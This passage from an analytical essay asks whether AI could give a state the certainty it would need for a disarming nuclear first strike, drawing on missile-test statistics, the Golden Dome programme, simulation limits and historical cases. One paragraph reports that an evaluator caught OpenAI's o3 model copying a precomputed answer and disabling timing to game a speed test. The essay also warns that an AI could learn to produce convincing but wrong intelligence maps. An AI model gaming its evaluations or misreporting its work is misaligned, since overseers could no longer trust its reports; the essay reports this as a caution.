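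Experience with similar missiles can replace some tests. If it is worth 200 clean tests, engineers need only 99 more to reach 299. But suppose they also think there is a 2 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would appear only in war and ruin the whole attack. Ten thousand clean tests would leave that figure at 2 per cent, four times the peacetime threshold, because the tests would go equally well with or without the fault. If the fault would instead show up in one test in ten, 30 clean tests would cut the 2 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Whether a test could expose the fault therefore matters more than how many times the leader repeats it.

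The Hubble Space Telescope shows how a common-cause failure can get past careful testing. The contractor shaped its main mirror using a measuring device in which one lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. The mirror passed a check against the same device, and staff dismissed the readings from two simpler instruments that showed the error. Astronomers discovered the fault only after the telescope reached orbit in 1990.

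### The interceptor record

The American homeland defense system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, launches interceptors from Alaska and California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" meant to ram a warhead in space. By the end of 2021, the US Missile Defense Agency counted 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts since 1999, or 63 per cent. It had earlier counted ten in 18 (Missile Defense Agency, 2018). Successes rose by two with only one more attempt, apparently because the agency credited two successes to a single test in March 2019, when it fired two interceptors at one target. The U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* describes another success in December 2023, which would bring the total to 13 in 20.

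With so few tests, one disputed result noticeably changes the success rate. The Pentagon counted nine successes in 17 attempts (53 per cent), while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* counts eight (47 per cent). In the disputed test, the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, scored it "a hit, but not a kill".

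Many of the attempts also used interceptors that differed from the ones on duty. By 2012, the Missile Defense Agency had made 15 attempts. Only five used interceptors in their operational configuration, and three of those five succeeded.

In a real attack, the United States would fire several interceptors at each warhead. If four interceptors each had a 63 per cent chance of hitting, and their failures were independent, all four would miss only about 2 per cent of the time. But the failures might not be independent, because interceptors of the same design can share a flaw. In December 2010, a test of the newest kill vehicle failed because vibration disrupted its guidance unit. The agency had already put interceptors of the same design on duty, and a corrected version didn't intercept a target until June 2014. Firing four of the uncorrected interceptors at one warhead would have given much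 less protection than the 2 per cent figure suggests.

The tests have also been easier than a war would be. The system didn't face a target in the class of an intercontinental missile until May 2017, 18 years after the first attempt, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Homeland Missile Defense System Successfully Intercepts ICBM Target* (2017). The target in December 2023 was an intermediate-range missile, which flies more slowly. In an older report quoted by the blog Alert 5, the Pentagon's test office criticized the flights for not covering enough of a real attack's conditions to check the agency's simulations.

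That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), still reports much the same problem. In its review of fiscal 2024, DOT&E put the need for realistic stand-ins for enemy missiles first among the five main challenges for missile defence. It also wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* that realistic conditions "routinely reveal" new ways for weapons to fail. Tests without those conditions may therefore miss the failures a president most needs to know about.

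*Missile Defense* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the Missile Defense Agency carried out only six of nine planned flight tests, three of nine ground tests and two of seven cyber tests in fiscal 2022. New equipment starts with no test record. A radar meant to help tell warheads from decoys first tracked a target like an intercontinental missile in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency’s long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025). The next interceptor is at an earlier stage. As it moves into manufacturing, it has problems with its rocket motor, guidance instruments and sensors, the agency's director told senators, according to Defense One (2026).

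The system can still be useful for its stated job of stopping a few simple missiles from a country like North Korea. Improving the odds against one or two missiles is worth a lot to a government hoping to avoid war, but a government about to start a war needs much better odds. The public record is also incomplete, since DOT&E keeps its fuller assessment classified. A president would see that assessment, but the system would still have had only 20 intercept attempts, not 600.

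### The missile record

Offensive missiles have a better and longer record. In the early 1980s, according to Bunn and Tsipis, the United States typically flew a new land-based missile 25 to 30 times in the first stage of its deployment, and five to ten times a year after that. Thirty flights without a failure would rule out a failure rate above roughly 10 per cent.

The Air Force tried to make these tests representative. It chose missiles at random from those on duty and ordered their crews to bring them to alert in their silos. Any missile that didn't respond counted as a failure. The Air Force moved those that responded to California, replaced their warheads with instruments, and had a randomly chosen crew fire each one towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Engineers spent months studying the data and learned far more from each flight than whether the missile had worked.

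The Air Force still test-launches a few Minuteman III missiles a year. Its controllers had to destroy one in flight in July 2018 and another in November 2023. These failures show that a missile tested for half a century can still fail, though they don't establish a failure rate.

The submarine-launched Trident II has the most impressive record, with more than 190 successful flights since 1989. Even 190 successes with no failures would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1.6 per cent. Britain, which uses the same missile, had failures in 2016 and 2024, and counting just those two raises the limit to more than 3 per cent. An attacker can compensate for ordinary failures by aiming extra warheads at each target, so Trident's failure rate may well be low enough. It is harder to establish whether all the missiles would share some error in war that doesn't appear in tests.

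### Why good parts don't prove a good attack

Bunn and Tsipis looked for such errors in the attack that most worried Americans in 1983, a Soviet strike on 1,000 Minuteman silos with two warheads aimed at each. The standard calculation was that the strike would destroy about 72 per cent of the silos. They asked how far that figure would fall if the attacker's estimates were moderately wrong.

| What goes worse than expected | Silos destroyed |
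|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Accuracy is 10% poorer | 66% |
| Reliability is 10% lower | 67% |
| Explosive power is effectively 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos are 20% harder | 68% |
| The first explosions interfere with later warheads | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

They concluded that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the silos, and that anyone who quoted a more exact figure was misleading the public.

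Some of these uncertainties came from differences between test flights and a real war. The air over Kwajalein is among the calmest in the world. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000, and gravity varies slightly from one route to another. Other uncertainties remained because no country had ever exploded a nuclear weapon over a missile silo to see what would happen, or sent warheads through the debris of earlier explosions. A large attack would also need several hundred people to act on time, and no test could show how they would behave when they knew the attack was real.

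Their most important point is that many warheads can share the same error. If each of 2,000 warheads misses at random, the misses average out and the attacker can predict roughly how many targets will be hit. The result is much harder to predict if one mistake, such as a slightly wrong map of a missile field, shifts them all in the same direction. Firing more missiles down the same test range can't reveal a mistake that exists only on the wartime route.

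An attacker with capability to spare can tolerate many moderate errors. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that warheads twice as accurate would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even if the other estimates were unfavourable. *ICBM vulnerability*, an article in the American Journal of Physics, predicted that American silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. Accuracy has improved greatly since Bunn and Tsipis wrote in 1983, so their percentages no longer describe a modern attack. A state far ahead in AI might do better still.

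Lieber and Press see the smaller warheads that accuracy makes possible as a way to avoid fallout. But an attacker that switches to them gives up some of the margin that protected it from shared errors.

### What the leader could check in peacetime

| Part of the attack | What the leader could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Whether the AI's reported positions match later sightings | Whether it has missed a weapon that nobody ever sees, and whether it could keep up once the rival scattered its forces |
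| Destroying silos | Missile flights over its own test ranges | The rival's real silos, with many nuclear explosions close together |
| Intercepting missiles | Flights against its own targets and decoys | The rival's real decoys |
| Disabling the command network | A cyberattack on a copy of the network | The real network under attack |
| The rival's officers | Their behaviour in exercises it can observe | What they would do after a nuclear attack |
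| Its own crews | Drills and test launches | Whether all of them would carry out an order to start a nuclear war |
| The whole attack | Simulations and partial exercises | Everything happening at once |

The leader could test tracking better than any other part of an attack, and sceptics tend to understate this. If an AI system reports the positions of 100 launchers every day and other sensors later confirm them, the leader has 299 results within three days. It can collect them in secret and without firing anything. But the checks share the same software, and often the same weather and peacetime routine, so they are far from 299 independent tests. To test the complete map, the leader has to check each day whether every position was right. That gives one result a day, so it would take 598 days without an error to rule out an error rate of 0.5 per cent.

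Submarines offer fewer chances to test predictions. If the rival has five at sea and each comes home four times a year, the leader can compare predicted and actual arrivals only 20 times a year. At that rate, 299 successes would take 15 years. The leader could check more often by sending an aircraft or one of its own submarines to the reported position, at the risk of revealing its tracking ability to the rival.

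The cyberattack has the opposite problem, because the leader can test it as often as it likes, but only on a copy of the target. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that an attacker would need a virtual or perhaps a physical model of the rival's network, and that a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target. According to press accounts, the creators of Stuxnet had an unusually good copy, because Israel tested the worm on the same type of centrifuge that Iran was using. The worm still seems to have broken only about 1,000 of the Iranian plant's several thousand centrifuges, and it spread to computers around the world, where security companies found it. Those results were good enough for sabotage, but similar results would make a disarming strike fail.

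Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues states the problem most broadly. He calls a disarming strike "one off", idiosyncratic and untestable, unlike running a national air traffic system, where controllers also face a complicated task but handle thousands of flights a day and learn from their mistakes. A strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody had tried together, and Fearon can't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

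He is right about the attack as a whole, but people can sometimes have good reason to expect something to work even if they can't rehearse it. NASA identified 344 single points of failure on the James Webb Space Telescope and could never rehearse its complete unfolding in space. The unfolding worked the first time, in January 2022. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one of that design before, because its physicists were confident that it would work.

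In both cases, however, the builders had the whole device in front of them, and nobody was trying to make it fail. The Americans also risked much less at Hiroshima than a president would in a disarming strike. If the bomb hadn't gone off, they would have lost the bomb and some of their secrets.

### Simulation as a substitute

A leading state that can't rehearse the attack could simulate it, and AI would probably make the simulations much better. The Pentagon already relies on simulation. DOT&E notes that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live tests, and its *2025 Annual Report* describes modelling as a way to evaluate weapons in more situations than live tests can cover.

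The office also insists on checking the models against live data, and missile defence falls short of that standard. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*, reported that the test office had warned of gaps in the simulations it needs to judge new interceptors, and that the Missile Defense Agency was withdrawing money from a modelling project.

The strongest precedent for trusting simulation is the American nuclear stockpile. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then, the directors of its weapons laboratories have reported every year on whether the warheads are still safe and reliable. Their scientists run detailed simulations on some of the world's fastest computers, and the government relies on that work to keep thousands of warheads in service. Perhaps a state could rely on simulation in the same way to test an attack.

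But scientists check those simulations against the results of more than 1,000 explosive tests, most of them from before 1992. Each year they also take some warheads apart, measure how the materials have aged, and test the non-nuclear parts. Most of their work is to show that a design that once worked hasn't changed in a way that matters.

Bunn and Tsipis give an example of what can happen without such tests. In its first three tests, a new warhead for the Minuteman III fell well short of the explosive power that theory had predicted. Its designers understood the physics as well as anyone, but they had to modify the warhead before it reached full power in the fourth test.

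A simulated disarming strike has neither of these foundations. There has never been a real one to compare it with, and the leader can't take apart the rival's submarines, decoys and command network to see how they work, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong about how many launchers the rival has, having an AI run the simulation a billion times won't correct the error.

Simulations are more useful for finding reasons not to attack. If the attack fails whenever the rival has hidden two extra launchers, planners have found a weakness they can investigate. Success in every run would show only that the attack would defeat every rival they thought of. Fearon accepts that AI might improve such forecasts, but thinks it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or "highly misleading".

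### When an AI claims to be certain

Lalwani imagines an AI that tells the president it is 100 per cent certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. No set of tests could establish that claim. If the AI had claimed certainty 299 times before and been right every time, the president could be fairly confident that it is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time in cases of that kind. But that record would cover only claims that people could check, whereas the president is asking about weapons that China has taken great care to hide.

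An AI can do well in tests for reasons that don't carry over to the real task. In 2018 researchers in New York found that software trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays had also learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. This helped it guess, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. But it often did worse on images from other hospitals. An AI trained on peacetime pictures might similarly learn where China usually parks its launchers, and do badly when the crews broke their routine.

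The tests themselves contain mistakes. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues examined ten widely used test sets and estimated that, on average, about 3 per cent of the answers in the answer key were wrong. An AI that always agreed with such a key would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. An intelligence agency that marks its AI's answers against its own records would have the same problem, because it can't measure an error rate of one in 1,000 with records that are wrong more often than that.

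An AI may also find a way to score well without doing the task. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a faster program, found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned it as its own, and disabled part of the timing. METR caught this because it could read what the model had done. People checking a map of hidden weapons might not know the right answer, and an AI trained to satisfy them could learn to produce maps that look convincing.

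A second AI asked to check the first may overlook launchers under the same kind of camouflage net if both were trained on the same satellite pictures. A check from a different source, such as a spy at the base, would be more useful to the president.

A better AI would give the president something that people could check along with its conclusions, such as a list of positions for aircraft to visit. For some questions it could supply a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. Such a proof could show that the leader's launch software does exactly what its designers specified, but not that China has 100 launchers rather than 101.

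So a president who examined the claim carefully would have good reason to treat "100 per cent" as something lower, perhaps much lower. But not every president would ask for proof that a disarming strike would work, and the lack of it would restrain only those who did. In December 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that the case that Iraq had banned weapons was a "slam dunk". The United States invaded three months later and found no stockpiles. Tenet later said that people had taken the phrase out of context, but the intelligence agencies had also expressed high confidence in writing. A president considering an attack on a nuclear power would be risking much more than Bush was, and might ask harder questions for that reason.

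## Timelines: whether the lead would last long enough

A president who insists on proof that the country's cities would survive has to get it before the lead runs out. While the leading state builds and tests its attack, the rival can protect its weapons, and the rival's own AI keeps improving.

### The timing condition

Let D, B, V and P be the times the leader needs to design the attack, build it, verify that it works and decide to use it. Let R be the time until the rival has effective countermeasures in place, and C the time until the rival catches up in AI, both counted from the day the leader starts. The leader has a window of vulnerability to exploit only if

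D + B + V + P < R and D + B + V + P < C

R includes the time the rival takes to notice that anything is wrong, so it could be very long if the leader works in secret. C is a rougher limit, because a rival that catches up in AI still has to use it to protect its forces. It could use its new system to check which of its launchers are visible and move them within days. If it needed a slower remedy, such as building new submarines, the leader would still have some time after C.

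The table shows two cases. In the slow case, the leader needs new satellites to track launchers, as well as new interceptors in orbit, and has a generous lead of five years. In the fast case, AI learns to locate the rival's weapons from intelligence the leader already collects, and the leader destroys them with existing warheads. Its lead is seven months, roughly the same as today's. Most of the other numbers are illustrative.

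| Months | Slow case: new satellites and interceptors | Fast case: better analysis of existing intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 2 |
| Build | 72 | 0 |
| Verify | 24 | 20 |
| Decide | 6 | 1 |
| **Total for the leader** | **114** | **23** |
| Rival has countermeasures | 72 | never, unless it finds out |
| Rival catches up in AI | 60 | 7 |

The leader fails in both cases, but for different reasons. In the slow case, building takes too long. Even if AI cut the design and decision times to zero, the leader would need eight years, and the rival would be ready in six. If only the building time were shortened, the leader would have to build everything in under 18 months to finish within its five-year lead.

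In the fast case the attacker has nothing to build, but testing takes longer than the lead lasts. Ruling out an error rate of 0.5 per cent requires 598 days of faultless daily maps, or about 20 months. A president frightened enough to accept a 20 per cent risk would need only 14 such days, and the total would then fall to three and a half months, half the length of the lead. This calculation favours the attacker, because it allots the president's whole tolerance for risk to errors in the map and leaves none for missiles that misfire. Still, it suggests that a short lead protects the rival mainly when the president is not frightened enough to accept such a high risk.

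### How long weapons take to build

Governments in a hurry have built new weapons much faster than they usually do.

| Programme | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | 1942 | First test, July 1945 | 3 years |
| Polaris (submarine-launched missile) | 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 4 years |
| Minuteman (silo-based missile) | 1958 | First missiles on alert, October 1962 | almost 5 years |
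| Starlink (internet satellites) | First large batch, May 2019 | About 7,000 in orbit, early 2025 | 6 years |
| F-35 (fighter aircraft) | 2001 | First squadron ready for combat, 2015 | 14 years |

The Polaris missile shows the danger of haste. In the mid-1960s engineers found that a mechanical fault could have stopped a large share of its warheads from exploding. The fault did little harm to deterrence, because Moscow couldn't count on it. But a president who had relied on those warheads to disarm the Soviet Union might have lost American cities.

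Starlink is the best evidence that thousands of satellites can reach orbit within a few years, but its satellites only have to relay messages, which is easier than hitting a missile.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the current programme closest to what an attacker would need. Its stated purpose is to defend the United States, but an attacker would need the same kinds of sensors and interceptors to stop retaliation by any missiles that survived a disarming strike.

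The schedule has already slipped. In May 2025 Trump said the shield would cost $175 billion and be ready in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. A year later the official cost was $185 billion and the target date was 2035, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. In September 2026 the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, split it into two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). In the first, the Pentagon is due to connect existing equipment by 2028 to stop a rogue state's missiles or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, depends on technology that isn't ready, such as directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

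The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares independent estimates for Congress, put the cost of everything in Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). Most of that would go on 7,800 satellites armed with interceptors. According to SpacePolicyOnline, each satellite costs $22 million and lasts five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. Together, the 7,800 satellites could engage ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes the CBO as saying that such a shield could not "fully counter a large attack" from Russia or China.

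The official and independent cost estimates can't be used to check each other because they are for different systems. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports that Guetlein calls outside estimates false because they don't price what he is building. It also reports that David Mosher, who leads the CBO's national security work, says he knows nothing about what Guetlein is building because the programme office won't meet his staff.

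The programme is still at an early stage. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first ground tests for interceptors in space. By the end of November the Pentagon had dropped five companies, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition for poor results at that stage, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX is still competing to build hardware. Flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein has told lawmakers that he doesn't yet know whether he can build the interceptors affordably at scale, and that he won't put them into production if he can't.

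Funding may delay the work more than engineering. Trump asked Congress for $18 billion for Golden Dome in 2027 through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader has suggested that this money is unlikely to come. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee also doubts that the programme will have enough money. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) cites the price, partisan disputes and branding that ties the shield to Trump personally as threats to the programme. A programme that runs until 2035 also has to survive the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. A leading state could avoid some of these disputes by building in secret, but it would be hard to hide spending of hundreds of billions of dollars.

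### Whether AI could make building cheaper

Pimpale would reply that these are the costs and delays of building without much help from AI. The tenfold saving he expects by the mid-2030s doesn't depend on progress in robotics.

His evidence includes the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work takes another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by between a half and two-thirds. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for technicians, production-line engineers, materials and parts. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut these remaining costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

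Pimpale gives some reason to think it could. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, which manufacturers have to recover from a small number of sales. But a leader that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over many more units, with or without AI. Mass production might bring much of the saving Pimpale expects, and the rival could use it too.

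Pimpale's larger claim is that AI could shift the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can always afford to add another missile. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the leader can afford to keep up.

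His example pairs one interceptor with one missile. But at any moment, most orbiting interceptors are in the wrong place to hit a particular missile, which is why the CBO's design needs 780 satellites for each missile it can engage. At $22 million each, the 780 satellites would cost about $17 billion. A tenfold saving would cut that to $1.7 billion. If a new missile and its silo cost the rival $200 million, the leader would still spend more than eight dollars for every dollar the rival spent.

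If a first strike destroyed 19 in 20 silos, the leader would need only a twentieth as much defence, on average, for each silo the rival added. That defence would cost about $86 million after the tenfold saving, plus the cost of the warheads aimed at the silo. The ratio would then favour the leader, as Pimpale says. But this works only if the rival's missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. If the rival launches on warning, the leader again pays $1.7 billion per missile, and the rival has had to build only reliable sensors.

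Pimpale's saving would also make a large shield affordable for a superpower to build and maintain. At today's estimated price, his 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion, plus about $440 billion a year to replace those that wore out. A tenfold saving would cut this to $220 billion and $44 billion a year. At the CBO's ratio, the interceptors could engage about 128 missiles launched together.

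### Whether AI could make building faster

Cheaper weapons don't necessarily arrive sooner. The most ambitious claims about speed come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

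In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describe how such progress could spread to factories. AI would first direct human workers and later run robots that could build more robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years. A state with that kind of industry could build satellites far faster than any existing programme, but developing the industry would take several years.

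A century of progress in a decade means working ten times as fast. An eight-year weapons programme would then take about ten months, but only if every step sped up that much. Some steps can't speed up much, because engineers have to fly a missile to see whether it works, and a rocket has to reach orbit before anyone can test what it carries. If such steps still take 1.6 years, a fifth of the original eight, and everything else goes ten times as fast, the programme takes about 2.2 years. Faster AI could shorten the other steps further, but the programme would still take at least 1.6 years.

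Pimpale acknowledges this limit, which is an example of Amdahl's law in computing. He estimates that a state could become able to disarm its rivals two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. That isn't absurd given how long the Manhattan Project and Polaris took. But those programmes each produced one kind of weapon, while his scenario requires satellites, underwater drones, interceptors and more accurate missiles to be ready together, so the state would have to wait for the slowest of them.

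Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues, including James Fearon, add that even a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production. Golden Dome supports their point, since it has run into difficulties in Congress before launching any interceptors into space. But a government that feared for its survival could suspend many procurement rules, as governments do in major wars, so this objection is weakest in the kind of crisis in which a leader might consider a first strike.

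### How large the lead is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Pimpale also uses the seven-month figure. A breakout that took two to five years, as he proposes, would require a lead about three to nine times as long.

Epoch's estimate compares how well publicly known models do on tests of general ability. It doesn't cover systems that companies or armed forces keep to themselves, and it can't show how well either country's military uses the models it has. It also gives little indication of how many copies of a model each country can run. A country with fewer advanced chips can match its rival's best model but run far fewer copies, which would matter a great deal if the copies were designing weapons.

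A seven-month lead could also become much more significant. If AI research sped up tenfold, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. The leader could use its better AI to improve its AI further, so the gap might widen. This is the best argument that a small lead today could become a large one, and it depends on the leader's research speeding up before the rival's does.

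Delaney points out that China may expect to stay close behind by stealing American models, perhaps even after AI starts speeding up AI research. He also gives the counterargument that China may have too few chips to compete even with identical models. Pimpale suspects that today's companies are close to one another partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. Governments could restrict that movement, which would make a long lead more likely. He is very unsure which country would lead, but thinks slower AI progress would favour China because of its industrial strength.

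### What the rival would notice

Foreign satellites cannot detect a better program for analysing satellite pictures. The rival might learn of the program from a spy, or from odd behaviour, such as American ships repeatedly turning up near its submarines. Otherwise it might not respond at all, and R in the timing condition would be very long.

Hardware is much harder to hide. Pimpale's method for finding submarines needs large constellations of radar satellites to search for their wakes and laser satellites to search underwater in clear weather, to a depth of about 200 metres. Sanchez doubts both the radar and laser techniques. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Rivals can watch rockets launch and track the satellites they put into orbit. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of one radar constellation in 2028, so Russia and China already know about it.

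Pimpale considers an attacker that conceals its preparations, such as by passing off a constellation of weapons as data centres in space. He accepts that a single spy could ruin the plan. The weapons would also be hard to test secretly, so a president who wanted proof that they worked would have to risk revealing them.

An attacker that relied on software alone could keep its secret but would have no new way of stopping the missiles its strike missed. Suppose its map of the rival's weapons is perfect and it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target. Without a missile defence, it has about a 71 per cent chance of destroying all of the 34 or so warheads China had deployed in January 2026. q is then about 29 per cent, which is too high even for the frightened president. In the fast case, the leader would therefore need more reliable attacks as well as a better map. Aiming several warheads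 at each target might make the attacks more reliable, so long as the warheads didn't share a fault.

### What the rival could do in time

The quickest countermeasures need no new weapons. A rival can send its launchers out of their garrisons within days, put more submarines to sea within weeks, and order its forces to launch on warning as soon as it trusts its sensors. R could therefore be only a few weeks once the rival is alarmed, so whether the lead lasts long enough depends almost entirely on how soon the rival notices.

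Adding missiles takes longer. About five years after satellites revealed China's new silos, China had loaded roughly 100 missiles into them. If that pace is typical, another rival would also need about five years to make a large difference. Pimpale thinks a leader with better AI could keep up with such a build-up at lower cost. That is plausible if the new missiles stay in their silos, but much less so if the rival fires them on warning of an attack.

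New kinds of delivery system take even longer to develop. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, in 2018 as one of Russia's answers to American defences. In October 2025, 23 years after the treaty ended, he announced a test of it running on its reactor. A government that began such a project only after seeing interceptors in orbit would probably be too late, unless AI sped up its work as well. Russia's early start protects it against defences the United States has not yet built.

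A rival could also slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence that they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give one of them dominance. They describe a ladder of steps:

- spying on the project
- secretly corrupting its training runs or damaging its chips
- openly attacking data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons
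- bombing them
- widening the conflict to targets unrelated to AI

They believe this threat already exists and want governments to make it more stable, for example by stating how they would respond to particular acts and by putting data centres far from cities. A leader could bury its data centres for protection, but they estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as usual. That would add years to the leader's schedule.

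Delaney is less confident that sabotage would work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI work by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives his overall estimate of about 25 per cent that sabotage would work. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. All three inputs are judgements, but they show how a plan meant to prevent dominance and avoid conflict could instead start one.

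A six-month delay would be nearly as long as today's lead. Sabotage could therefore end the lead by slowing an American project without stopping it, as long as China's own projects continued. But Delaney notes that attacking American AI while racing ahead at home would probably provoke escalation, and he thinks China might agree to slow down too.

Pimpale argues that sabotage has to come early, because by the time the lead is large, the leader will already have trained the systems it needs. This is only partly right, because trained systems still need data centres to run in, and destroying those could slow the design of weapons even after training had finished. But China would have to attack a nuclear-armed country's territory to prevent something that hadn't yet happened. Delaney adds that AI progress has no clear threshold that would justify an attack, since a country can add computing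 power a little at a time.

Rendall and colleagues doubt for similar reasons that a state would start a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. For the last point, they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

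### How preparing for certainty could start a war

The leading state can't become certain of success without extensive building and testing, much of which would alarm its rival. Silos and submarines last for decades, so planners in Moscow and Beijing have to think now about what American defences could do in 2035. They can't assume that Golden Dome will stop only North Korean missiles, since Trump's order also named "peer" adversaries. In November 2026, El Cronista described a Congressional Research Service report that raised the question of how Russia and China might respond.

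If the rival responded by keeping more missiles ready to fire, American satellites would detect launchers leaving their garrisons and crews practising rapid launches. Officials who considered their own programme defensive might read this as preparation for an attack, and a president who feared an attack would accept a higher risk in striking first. Rendall and colleagues, like Mueller, warn that fear could also make the rival quick to fire in a crisis.

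Waiting for certainty can add more risk than it removes. To use invented figures, suppose a leader could strike today with a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, and that five more years of building and testing would reduce this to 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the preparations add a 2 per cent chance of war each year, through false alarms, sabotage that escalates or attacks on the new satellites. Over five years that comes to nearly 10 per cent, about twice the risk the preparations were meant to remove. A leader that wanted the capability only as insurance, and never intended to attack, would run the same risk.

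The danger would probably grow as the work neared completion. The rival would know that sabotage might soon come too late. The leading state might know that the rival's AI was about to catch up, and that waiting to finish its own tests would mean losing the chance to strike. A president who had demanded 20 months of testing at the start might accept much less with one month left.

Pimpale mentions a treaty as one way out, limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power each side uses for military research. He doubts that the leading state would sign one, because only the side that is behind would gain. But if preparing for a disarming strike carries a risk of war anywhere near 10 per cent, the leading state would also gain a good deal by avoiding that risk. Verification may be the harder problem. Each side can count the other's satellites from the ground, so a limit on interceptors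 in orbit would be fairly easy to check, but nobody has a comparable way to check that the other side hasn't written a better program for finding submarines.

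## Historical cases: states that could have struck first

No state has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival by striking first, but several have considered it, and historians can now read some of the advice their leaders received.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could not hit American cities, so q, the probability of nuclear retaliation, was zero.

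Some prominent people wanted to use this advantage. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought Washington should threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. Winston Churchill, by then out of office, privately favoured an ultimatum too.

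President Truman had practical reasons to ignore calls to strike the Soviet Union first. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. Truman also disliked the bomb. In 1948 he told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that it was for wiping out women and children and was not a military weapon.

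The American nuclear monopoly is poor evidence that fear of losing cities restrains governments, because Truman held back when American cities were in no danger. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite it as an example of moral and political restraint. They may be right, but the United States also had little to gain from a strike with so few bombs. Truman's scruples weren't absolute either, since he had used two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none of its own.

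### A shrinking lead, 1949 to 1954

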